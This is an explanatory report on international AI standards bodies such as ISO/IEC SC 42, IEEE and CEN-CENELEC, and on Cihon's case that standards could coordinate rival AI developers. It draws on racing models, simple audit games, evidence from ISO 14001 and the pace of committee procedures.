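# International standards for AI governance and global coordination in research and development

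## What standards are and who writes them

An international standard is a document, agreed by experts from many countries, that describes how a product, a test or an organisation should work. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, how laptops join Wi-Fi networks and how companies protect their data. Since the late 2010s, the organisations that publish them have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on practical matters such as vocabulary, data quality and testing.

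Some researchers and governments think shared standards could also help competing companies and states coordinate how they research and build advanced AI, and give outsiders a common measure for checking them. These competitors have little reason to trust one another's assurances about safety, and no world authority sets rules for all of them. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) makes the fullest case for this use of standards. Whether the argument holds depends partly on what kind of rule a standard is and who has the power to write one.

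### What counts as a standard

For this proposal, a standard is a documented rule or specification that a recognised body has agreed and that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Cihon also quotes a looser definition from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". Much of the interest in standards for AI comes from their use in judging conduct, because once a rule is written down, someone other than the developer can check whether the developer follows it. But the looser definition covers almost any norm, and people in AI policy do use "standards" to mean laws, pledges and company policies, which differ in who writes them and what happens to those who ignore them.

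A law binds everyone it covers, and a state can punish those who break it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever its head office is, and provides for fines. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work, is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break any law. One common way for a voluntary standard to acquire legal force is for legislators to refer to it for technical detail.

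Treaties bind the states that ratify them and usually reach companies only through those states' own laws. One example is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Diplomats negotiate treaties, and parliaments often have to approve them. Engineers and other specialists write standards, which no country has to ratify. Treaties sometimes draw on standards. Cihon notes, for example, that the International Maritime Organization's treaty on safety of life at sea refers to ISO product standards.

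A statement of principles may carry moral weight, but it usually contains little that anyone could check. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a 2017 conference, and by Cihon's count about 1,300 AI and robotics researchers and 2,500 other people had signed them two years later. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but an auditor could not tell from it which practices to examine. A standard on the same subject would have to list the steps a team should take and the records it should keep.

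Company policies can be far more specific than that, but a single firm writes each one and can change it. OpenAI, in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from advanced systems. OpenAI and Anthropic published the earliest such policies in late 2023. More than a dozen developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have since published their own, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Each policy applies only to the company that wrote it, and nothing requires two companies to define a dangerous capability in the same way.

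A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers often call a popular one "the standard", which causes confusion because a benchmark does not specify what score is good enough, who should run the test or what should follow from a bad result. A committee can set these requirements by building the benchmark into a standard. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, reports that two standards in the ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI systems, now refer to its work.

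### Products, processes and proof

Standards can cover products or processes. A product standard concerns the properties of a thing, or how people measure and test them. Cihon includes terminology, functional requirements, testing methods and labelling in this category, so ISO/IEC 22989, a dictionary of AI terms, is a product standard, as is the Wi-Fi specification. A process standard concerns how an organisation works, such as how it manages quality or identifies and handles risks.

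ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known process standard for AI. Its drafters followed the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). Cihon reports that ISO/IEC 27001 had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries by 2017.

Process standards appeal to companies because a company can change its way of working once and use the new process for later products, rather than starting again with each one. But the link to any particular product is indirect. A developer could follow every step of a management standard, and truthfully say so, yet still release a model that behaves badly. Product test results apply only to the version tested, which is a problem in AI because developers update their models every few months. Overseeing AI development through standards probably requires both process standards and product tests.

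A standard also leaves open who checks that a company follows it. Any such check is called a conformity assessment. The cheapest form is self-declaration, in which the company checks itself and announces the result. A regulator can make these declarations more credible. Cihon describes arrangements in which a company that falsely declares compliance can later face enforcement.

In certification, an independent body examines a product or organisation and states in writing that it meets the standard. ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to separate firms. Cihon reports that certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, involves regular and intensive audits and could cost more than $100,000 in total for one facility. Companies in 171 countries nonetheless held more than 360,000 of these certificates in 2017.

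Companies commonly pay the certifiers that examine them, so someone has to check the certifiers. Accreditation is official confirmation that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. In late 2022 the international AI committee agreed to hold a ballot on a project to write a standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. That standard, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in 2025. A developer can now, in principle, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an auditor that a national accreditation body has assessed against ISO/IEC 42006. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not show that its models are safe.

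### ISO, IEC and their AI committee

The "ISO/IEC" before these standards' numbers refers to two organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an independent, non-governmental body founded in 1947 and based in Geneva. It has members from more than 170 countries, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. In both organisations, each country has one member, called its national body, and only national bodies can vote, not companies, universities or campaign groups.

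The term "non-governmental" needs care because ISO's members differ in their ties to government. The American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation, while China's belongs to a government agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation. In November 2026 that agency announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors such as manufacturing and smart cities, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, does not break the figure down by standards body. The figure is very unlikely to cover only the ISO and IEC committee on AI, which had published 40 documents in all by September 2025, and it may include drafts.

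ISO and IEC have shared a committee for information technology, JTC 1, since 1987. By Cihon's count, it has produced about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format. In 2017, JTC 1 decided to set up a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in Beijing in April 2018. ANSI runs its secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, an American, as the subcommittee's chair until the end of 2027.

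SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, the national bodies that vote on drafts, and 16 observing members, which can follow the work and comment. The committee had published six standards and was developing 22 more. By September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 published projects and 61 active ones, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts were taking part, about 250 attended the full meetings, and over a third of the national bodies came from developing countries. ISO's page for the committee now lists 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a figure counted on a different basis from the 40 but consistent with continued growth.

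SC 42 drafts its standards in smaller groups. Five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists their leaders in November 2024 as coming from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Other groups, shared with other committees, work on subjects that cut across fields, including software testing, health care and conformity assessment. Despite their rivalry, the United States, China and Russia are all listed by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) as participating members for the parent committee's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo.

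A company that wants to influence SC 42 has to go through a national body, which normally keeps a "mirror committee" to follow the international committee's work and settle the country's position. According to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025), the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) administers the mirror committee in the United States. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists Intel, Nvidia, the tractor maker John Deere, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the card network Visa and the National Security Agency among the committee's members. The country casts one vote, however many members the committee has. National bodies also appoint the experts in SC 42's working groups, so Cihon advised AI researchers to join a mirror committee first and then seek appointment.

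SC 42 gives "liaison" status to some organisations that don't belong to any country's delegation. They can read documents and contribute, but they can't vote. Those listed by ISO include the European Commission, the World Trade Organization, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI companies founded to develop good practice.

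### IEEE, ITU, the European bodies and industry groups

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes the standards for Wi-Fi and Ethernet. It has no national delegations. Individuals vote on some projects, and organisations such as companies vote on others. IEEE's published roster for its AI standards committee lists people by name, with affiliations that include Alibaba, Huawei, universities in Colombia and Spain and, in several cases, "Self". Joining is also easy. Cihon explains that when IEEE began a series on the ethics of autonomous systems, people could join by writing to a working group, although a related certification programme admitted only organisations that paid for a corporate membership.

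Governments hold the formal votes in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, but companies and universities can join its technical work. Cihon left ITU largely aside because its remit had historically focused on telecommunications, although it already had groups on machine learning in networks and on AI for health. ITU has since taken on a wider role in bringing standards bodies together. According to its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a database that opened at a Geneva summit in 2025 combines AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's basic protocols.

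CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts to ISO and IEC. Their members are the national bodies and committees of the EU countries and several neighbours. Many of these also belong to ISO or IEC, so the same experts may work in both the European and international organisations. The American and Chinese bodies have no vote in CEN or CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards meant to support the AI Act. SC 42 sends a representative to JTC 21, and the two committees can develop a text jointly under the Vienna Agreement, a cooperation pact between ISO and CEN.

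Much of what AI engineers call standards comes from outside these bodies. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, formed a new foundation around three contributions from industry, including the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. The new foundation's leading members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A group like this can act without waiting for national delegations, and engineers adopt its output because it is useful. Cihon points out that groups that produce software standards have no experience of monitoring and enforcing them around the world, but a protocol for connecting programs needs little enforcement.

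Industry groups have begun to fill gaps in the formal system. The Linux Foundation has launched the Appia Foundation to turn the general wording of international standards into criteria that an assessor can apply to a particular model or application. OpenAI helped to found Appia, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Ericsson.

### The origin of the proposal

Few of these AI standards existed when Cihon proposed in April 2019 that they could coordinate research and development. Cihon was then a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, funded the work. SC 42 was a year old, and its group on trustworthiness was still drafting three technical reports. IEEE had started in 2016 and was further along. China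 had already called for universal principles and standards on AI safety in a 2018 white paper, and the United States had made leadership in technical standards a priority in a February 2019 executive order.

Leading AI laboratories had mostly stayed out of standards work. Of these, Cihon found only Google and Microsoft on the American committee that mirrors SC 42, and none on the British one. Few of their staff had volunteered for IEEE's ethics series either, though this finding rests on observation of one working group and an interview with the chair of another. Cihon worried that without these laboratories, committees would write standards that help markets run smoothly and address ethical concerns, but not safety in fundamental research.

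Participation has since widened. By 2024 Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and the charity that paid for Cihon's report had joined Microsoft on the American committee. INCITS's *AI* lists a Google employee as vice chair, and OpenAI now says it also takes part in SC 42. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join a new INCITS project on the risks specific to frontier AI, which the Frontier Model Forum's director publicly supported.

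## Why standards might coordinate rival developers

A company that helps write a safety standard can still have good reason to ignore it, because following it may slow the company down while its rivals carry on. Cihon argues that standards can nonetheless coordinate rivals. The argument has five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Competition without common rules leads to neglect of safety. Laboratories may cut precautions to move faster, and governments may go easy on them to attract the industry. This holds only if precautions cost time or money and if being first is worth a great deal. Cihon admits that governments seldom compete to weaken their rules in practice, since laws and corporate investments are slow to change, but expects less of this inertia in AI because the stakes are higher.

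2. Experts from rival organisations can agree on useful rules. They have to know enough about making AI safe to have something worth writing down. Cihon noted in 2019 that researchers had not yet begun to work towards a consensus on safe procedures for advanced AI research.

3. Existing trade, legal and market pressures spread the rules. A trade agreement, a regulator or a large customer has to call for the standard, and the developers that matter most have to be within its reach.

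4. The rules can reach research as well as products. An outsider would need some way to see what happens inside a laboratory before it sells anything, and the laboratory would need a reason to let the outsider look.

5. Shared rules build trust and allow "partial openness" between laboratories. Publishing everything about an advanced system could be dangerous, while total secrecy leaves each laboratory guessing about the others. Cihon suggests a public commitment to a particular standard as a middle course, since it reveals something about a laboratory's practices without giving away its work. Rivals will believe the commitment only if a false one is likely to come to light.

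Cihon did not expect standards to achieve all this on their own. In the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* (2019), a short restatement of the case, Cihon conceded that malicious actors could ignore unenforced standards, and that businesses would prioritize the standards their markets needed, so safety standards for other stages of AI development might come slowly or not at all.

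### How a race could erode safety

Cihon cites a mathematical version of the first premise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI system, and assumes that a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability decides most races when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when μ is small.

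In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

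The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they take full precautions. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 settle at s = 0.5, a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

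Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this table, greater enmity and extra competitors never reduce the danger. At higher values of μ, however, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous.

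This complicates the case for partial openness. Cihon sketched two prototype standards, one for a safety process and one for measuring what AI systems can do. A shared measure of capability might help governments reach agreements, but it would also show laboratories how close their rivals were, which makes them less careful in this model. The model gives no such reason to hide information about precautions. The extra danger from a capability measure may be small in practice, since developers already publish benchmark scores.

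The model shows how neglect could arise but doesn't measure how often it does. It has a single winner and no regulators, customers or courts, and it assumes that safety precautions always slow development. A real company whose customers pay for reliability could lose sales by cutting precautions.

Standards could also speed up a race between developers. Common formats and procedures lower costs, and Cihon expects the savings to draw more money into research. Cihon argues that enforced safety standards, together with greater trust, can counteract the pressure to hurry. This depends on the enforcement, because companies that will adopt cost-saving standards without any policing may not do the same with costly safety standards.

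Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams on better terms could agree to move away from the equilibrium together. A standard could set out what they agreed to do, but each team might still do better by breaking the agreement.

### Network standards and enforced standards

Some agreements need no enforcement. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, working paper 2000, journal article 2001) distinguishes two kinds of problem that standards address. Both involve externalities, the effects of one party's choices on others.

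A network externality arises when a product or practice becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Cihon's example is a telephone, which is more useful if it can call many other phones than if it can call only the same model. Companies then face a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the others do. They may need an institution to settle on a design, and some may gain more from the choice than others, but once they have settled, none gains by abandoning it.

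Pollution is different because the polluter saves money while other people bear the harm. Abbott and Snidal compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Agreeing on a rule is not enough, because each party still gains by breaking it.

Cihon calls standards for coordination problems "network standards" and standards for problems like pollution "enforced standards". Abbott and Snidal's typology has another dimension, which separates physical or technological externalities from those that arise when governments make policy. Cihon replaced it with the distinction between products and processes, which gives four types:

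| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wi-Fi connections; the dimensions of shipping containers | Quality management (ISO 9001); information security (ISO/IEC 27001); managing software through its life cycle |
| Enforced | Sustainably sourced paper with a Forest Stewardship Council certificate; the EU's CE marking for product safety | Environmental management (ISO 14001); functional safety in road vehicles (ISO 26262); safety of robots that work alongside people |

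AI standards projects already fell into all four groups in January 2019. Cihon classed SC 42's vocabulary as a network product standard and IEEE's methods for addressing algorithmic bias as a network process standard. IEEE's project on AI systems that fail safely was an enforced product standard, and its certification framework for employers' handling of data was an enforced process standard.

These categories can overlap. Cihon treats information security standards as network standards because they spread good practices that companies want anyway. But a company that is careless with data also harms its customers, so these standards have some features of enforced standards too.

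Network standards should spread more easily, and certificate numbers are consistent with that. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118 valid certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001, more than twice the figure for the environmental standard ISO 14001. This is weak evidence, however, because ISO first published quality standards about a decade before ISO 14001.

Cihon thought an enforced process standard for safety in basic research was the least likely to arise without help, and expected one only if the AI community made a concerted effort to create it. Enforced standards depend on demand from outsiders, such as regulators, customers or the public, and this demand is weakest when the work is far from any sale. A car buyer can insist on a safety certificate, and a carmaker can insist on one from its suppliers. Basic research has no buyer to do this, and the people whom a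 dangerous experiment might harm may not know it is taking place.

### Two laboratories and one precaution

A small example shows what enforcement has to achieve. Two laboratories must each decide whether to take a costly precaution before training a model. The numbers show how much each laboratory values the result, with laboratory A's value first:

| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
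| A takes the precaution | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B takes the precaution, developer A gets 4 by skipping it and 3 by taking it. If B skips it, A gets 2 by skipping it and 1 by taking it. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping the precaution, and the same is true for B. So both skip it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both took it.

Now suppose an auditor detects a skipped precaution with probability p, and a laboratory caught skipping pays a fine, F. Skipping then costs pF on average. Against a careful rival, a laboratory now gets 4 − pF by skipping and 3 by taking the precaution. Against a rival that skips, it gets 2 − pF by skipping and 1 by taking the precaution. In both cases, taking the precaution is better once pF exceeds 1. A fine of 4 is enough if p is above 0.25. If the auditor catches only one in ten laboratories that skip, the fine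 has to exceed 10.

A standard defines the violation, so the auditor knows what to detect and the laboratories know in advance what will count, but it does not change these payoffs. The wording has to be precise because a vague rule can lead the auditor to accuse careful laboratories. If this happens with probability q, careful laboratories sometimes pay the fine too, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With a fine of 4, catching 40% of skippers is then not enough if the auditor also accuses 20% of careful laboratories.

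The threat of losing a certificate can deter cheating as a fine does. Suppose a certificate is worth R to its holder, and the auditor catches a cheating laboratory with probability p and withdraws its certificate. Against a careful rival, a certified laboratory gets 3 + R if it takes the precaution and an average of 4 + (1 − p)R if it cheats, so it does better by taking the precaution when pR exceeds 1. The certificate therefore has to be valuable, and the audit has to be good at catching cheating. If regulators and customers do not care who holds a certificate, R is close to zero and a laboratory has little reason to seek one.

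The outcome also depends on how much a laboratory gains by cheating. Suppose a laboratory that skipped while its rival was careful got 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoided a laboratory known to be careless. Each laboratory would then be careful if it expected its rival to be careful, since 3 is better than 2, and skip if it expected its rival to skip, since 2 is better than 1. Reassuring each that the other would be careful would be enough to move both to the better result, without fines.

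Cihon's claim about trust is strongest in this version of the game. In the original version, trust does not remove the incentive to cheat, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will behave well still gains by cheating. Real laboratories may face either situation, or different ones for different precautions. They are probably less tempted by a lapse that users would notice quickly than by one that would stay hidden inside a research project.

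### The record of ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is Cihon's main evidence that companies will take on real costs to follow an enforced standard. To be certified, a facility has to review its effects on the environment, draw up a plan for managing them, assign responsibility and arrange to correct problems, but it does not have to show that it pollutes less.

ISO 14001 appeared in 1996 and spread quickly. Umweltbundesamt's *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), a chart from Germany's environment agency, shows that certificates grew from 1,491 that year to 362,610 in 2017. ISO then changed its survey method, so later totals are not comparable with earlier ones. The total fell from 529,853 in 2022 to 300,410 in 2023, when China's accreditation body did not take part. The drop suggests that a large share of the certificates are Chinese. Quality Digest reports more than 670,000 certified organisations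 in the ISO Survey for 2024.

Trade helped ISO 14001 spread. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption where a country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (2021) pooled 20 years of studies and found substantial publication bias, meaning that some results were more likely than others to be published. It still found an effect of exporting after correcting for this bias.

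Joining can cost $100,000 or more per facility, according to Cihon, but Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), put the initial cost of setting up and auditing a system as low as $25,000. A company with ten facilities might therefore pay anything from $250,000 to $1 million. Companies also risk being punished by regulators if an outside auditor uncovers violations.

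To explain why companies pay, Potoski and Prakash compare the standard to a club. Members bear the cost of following its rules and in return share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. This reputation corresponds to R in the example of the two laboratories. All nine American environmental regulators they interviewed regarded certification as a sign of some commitment. Of the managers they interviewed at three certified plants, only one thought it signalled anything to consumers. The reputation seems to have mattered more to regulators than to consumers.

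Potoski and Prakash then tested whether joining the club changed behaviour, using records for 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, of which 151 had certificates by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent out of compliance. Simply comparing facilities with and without certificates could mislead, because facilities choose whether to join and those with middling records were the most likely to do so. The researchers therefore estimated each facility's probability of joining and used it to adjust their estimate of the certificate's effect. They also controlled for past compliance, inspections and state policies.

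By this estimate, certification cut the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which the paper rounds to about 25 days a year. The standard error is 3.4 points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Before adjustment the gap was only 1.1 points, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on whether the statistical model correctly accounts for which facilities join and why. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge the limits of an observational study, and they had no data on other voluntary programmes that might explain part of the effect.

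Regulators and managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits discouraged deliberate shirking. The researchers contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, a similar management programme run by the American chemical industry. An earlier study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that Responsible Care's members did not appear to reduce their emissions. The contrast fits the idea that audits matter, but Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence of why ISO 14001 worked and offered this explanation as a conjecture.

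A facility can obey the law more often without polluting less. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied emissions from more than 3,000 American facilities and found larger reductions at the certified ones, despite the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions. Other researchers have not consistently found the same, and Erauskin‐Tolosa, Zubeltzu‐Jaka and colleagues (2020), in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, described the field's findings as "scattered and inconclusive".

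*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) reviews 16 studies that measured environmental results directly instead of asking managers. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant difference, one had mixed results and one found a deterioration. Many of these studies provide only weak evidence. Four of the six that found no difference simply compared certified with uncertified sites, in samples of 72 to 126. One of the favourable studies reported that 75% of 264 certified American plants cut their toxic emissions after certification, but it had no uncertified plants for comparison, and emissions might have fallen anyway.

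Some of the unfavourable results are harder to dismiss. One study of 7,899 American manufacturing facilities between 1995 and 2001 found no significant link between certification and better performance. Another, of 2,690 South Korean plants from 2001 to 2014, found that certification made them less energy-efficient, although a separate study of 367 South Korean manufacturers associated it with lower carbon dioxide emissions. Certification at 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec reduced one measure of water pollution but had no significant effect on another.

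Recent work on large companies is more encouraging. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* followed 512 multinationals from 2013 to 2022 and measured how widely each had adopted ISO 14001. After controlling for a company's past performance, wider adoption was associated with lower energy use per unit of output, lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy and more use of renewable sources. It had little effect on the carbon intensity of the non-renewable energy companies still used.

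Averages may also hide a difference between heavy and light polluters. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied American makers of transport equipment and found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the top 10% of emitters. Even in that group, it did not reduce off-site releases.

One explanation for such uneven results is that some companies adopt the standard symbolically, producing the paperwork and passing the audit but carrying on much as before. In *Environmental management certification and environmental performance*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Díaz de Junguitu González de Durana (2020) examined 414 environmental statements from Spanish organisations registered under EMAS, the EU's environmental management scheme. Independent verifiers had checked every statement, yet only 48.27% of roughly 6,700 indicators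 showed a net improvement. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how the organisations would have done outside the scheme, but it does show that results can stay flat or worsen under a verified system. ISO says the 2026 edition of ISO 14001 makes performance, not process, "the defining measure".

Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that ISO 14001's effect on pollution also depended on how strict a country's own regulations were. Estonia's standards body, EVS, describes a study of 83 countries over more than two decades in *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions*. The study linked certification to lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output, most strongly in countries with better governance and enforcement. However, the laws in such countries may explain both more certificates and lower emissions, and standards bodies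 have an interest in favourable findings. Potoski and Prakash did not claim in 2005 that ISO 14001 would still work if mandatory rules were weaker, which is a reason to doubt that a voluntary AI standard could substitute for missing regulation.

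## How committees reach agreement, how long it takes and who takes part

Cihon's second premise was that experts from rival organisations can agree on useful rules. ISO and IEC have settled procedures for this, which allow a committee to go ahead without everyone's support. The work often takes years, though, and the result depends on who can afford to take part.

### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement in which no important interested party keeps opposing a substantial issue. The committee also has to try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus "need not imply unanimity", so if one country still objects after a full discussion, the committee's leaders have to judge whether the objection is serious enough to hold up the draft.

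To pass the main vote, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it (ISO, 2020). ISO does not count abstentions. Every ISO member can take part in this vote, including countries outside the committee.

Suppose 40 of SC 42's 49 participating members vote yes or no on a draft, the other nine abstain, and 20 countries from outside the committee also vote. The draft passes if at least 27 participating members vote yes and no more than 15 of the 60 votes are no. It would pass if 13 participating members and two other countries opposed it, but fail if one more participating member voted no.

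No country has a veto under these rules, even if it is home to several leading AI laboratories. This makes agreement easier to reach but can make it less useful. If the 13 opponents included the United States and China, the standard would still be valid, but the companies that build most frontier AI would have little reason to follow it. Coordinating rival developers requires the support of a few particular countries, and the vote total does not show whether those countries support the standard.

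### From proposal to publication

An ISO project can go through six stages. The voting rules for proposals come from ISO's summary of its procedure.

| Stage | What happens | What the project needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's members vote for three months on whether to start | A majority in favour, and at least five members that actively support the work and name experts |
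| Preparatory | A working group writes a first draft | A draft that the group considers ready |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members vote and comment for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote on a final text | The same thresholds |
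| Publication | ISO issues the standard | |

A committee that already has a mature draft can skip the preparatory and committee stages. A draft that passes its enquiry vote goes straight to publication unless the committee's leaders want another vote.

ISO gives each project a deadline of 18, 24 or 36 months from the approval of its proposal. Most of the new projects that ISO (2026) listed in May 2026 were on the 36-month track.

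The two compulsory ballots together take only about six months. Much of the remaining time goes into drafting and answering comments. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft on risk management. JTC 21 has since put strict time limits on resolving comments. These limits speed up the work but leave less time for reconciling opposing views, which is part of how ISO and IEC define consensus.

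### One project and the pace of AI

On 30 October 2024, SC 42's members began voting on whether to start ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible. According to Genorma's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), the project would cover where risks come from, who faces them at each stage of a system's life, and how to analyse and control them.

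Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, lists no step after that ballot opened. A three-month vote would have ended in January 2025, so the entry probably doesn't reflect the project's present stage. If members approved the project that month, the publication deadline would be July 2026 if they chose the 18-month track, or January 2028 if they chose the 36-month track.

AI models can change a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27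 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

If the length of the tasks doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles ten times during a 36-month project, so the tasks would be about a thousand times longer at the end than at the start. Nobody knows whether the pace will hold for three years, but the objection doesn't depend on that exact pace. If each doubling took twice as long, the tasks would still become 32 times longer.

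As models take on longer tasks, the parts of a standard most likely to become obsolete are those that depend on what models can do, such as a list of risks or a test for a dangerous ability. A rule that developers must keep records of their tests could remain useful for much longer. Schiff (2026) analyzed more than 500 AI standards in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* and still counts slow development among the main problems they face.

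### Ways to keep up

A technical specification may not come out much sooner than a full international standard, even though it needs only a two-thirds vote within the committee and does not go to all ISO members. ISO's list from May 2026 has at least seven proposed technical specifications on the 36-month track, including guidelines for managing the use of AI in space systems.

Committees can also publish a standard early and revise it later. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years and technical specifications after three, and members can start a revision sooner. Revision can still be slow. SC 42 published its dictionary of AI terms in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made generative AI widely known. ETUC reported in December 2025 that an amendment on generative AI had been approved only towards the end of that year, with comments still attached. The update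 took over three years, even though vocabulary is less contentious than a safety requirement.

Schiff proposes "living standards", which experts would update continually, and task forces that could respond quickly to new developments. These would help with tests and lists of risks, but an auditor needs a fixed text to audit against, and a company needs time to adapt to each change. Frequent updates would also favour organisations with enough staff to follow them. A committee could keep the main requirements stable and put the parts that date quickly in an annex with a shorter procedure, though members would still have to trust whoever controlled the annex.

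In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a pilot project to speed up drafting by writing "zero drafts" of AI standards. NIST gathers comments from anyone who wants to contribute, prepares a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. A good zero draft could save months of work in the preparatory stage. But even if a committee accepted every word, the three-month vote on the proposal and the 12-week vote on the draft would still take nearly six months, long enough for METR's measure to triple at its recent pace. Other countries might also hesitate to accept a text from an American agency.

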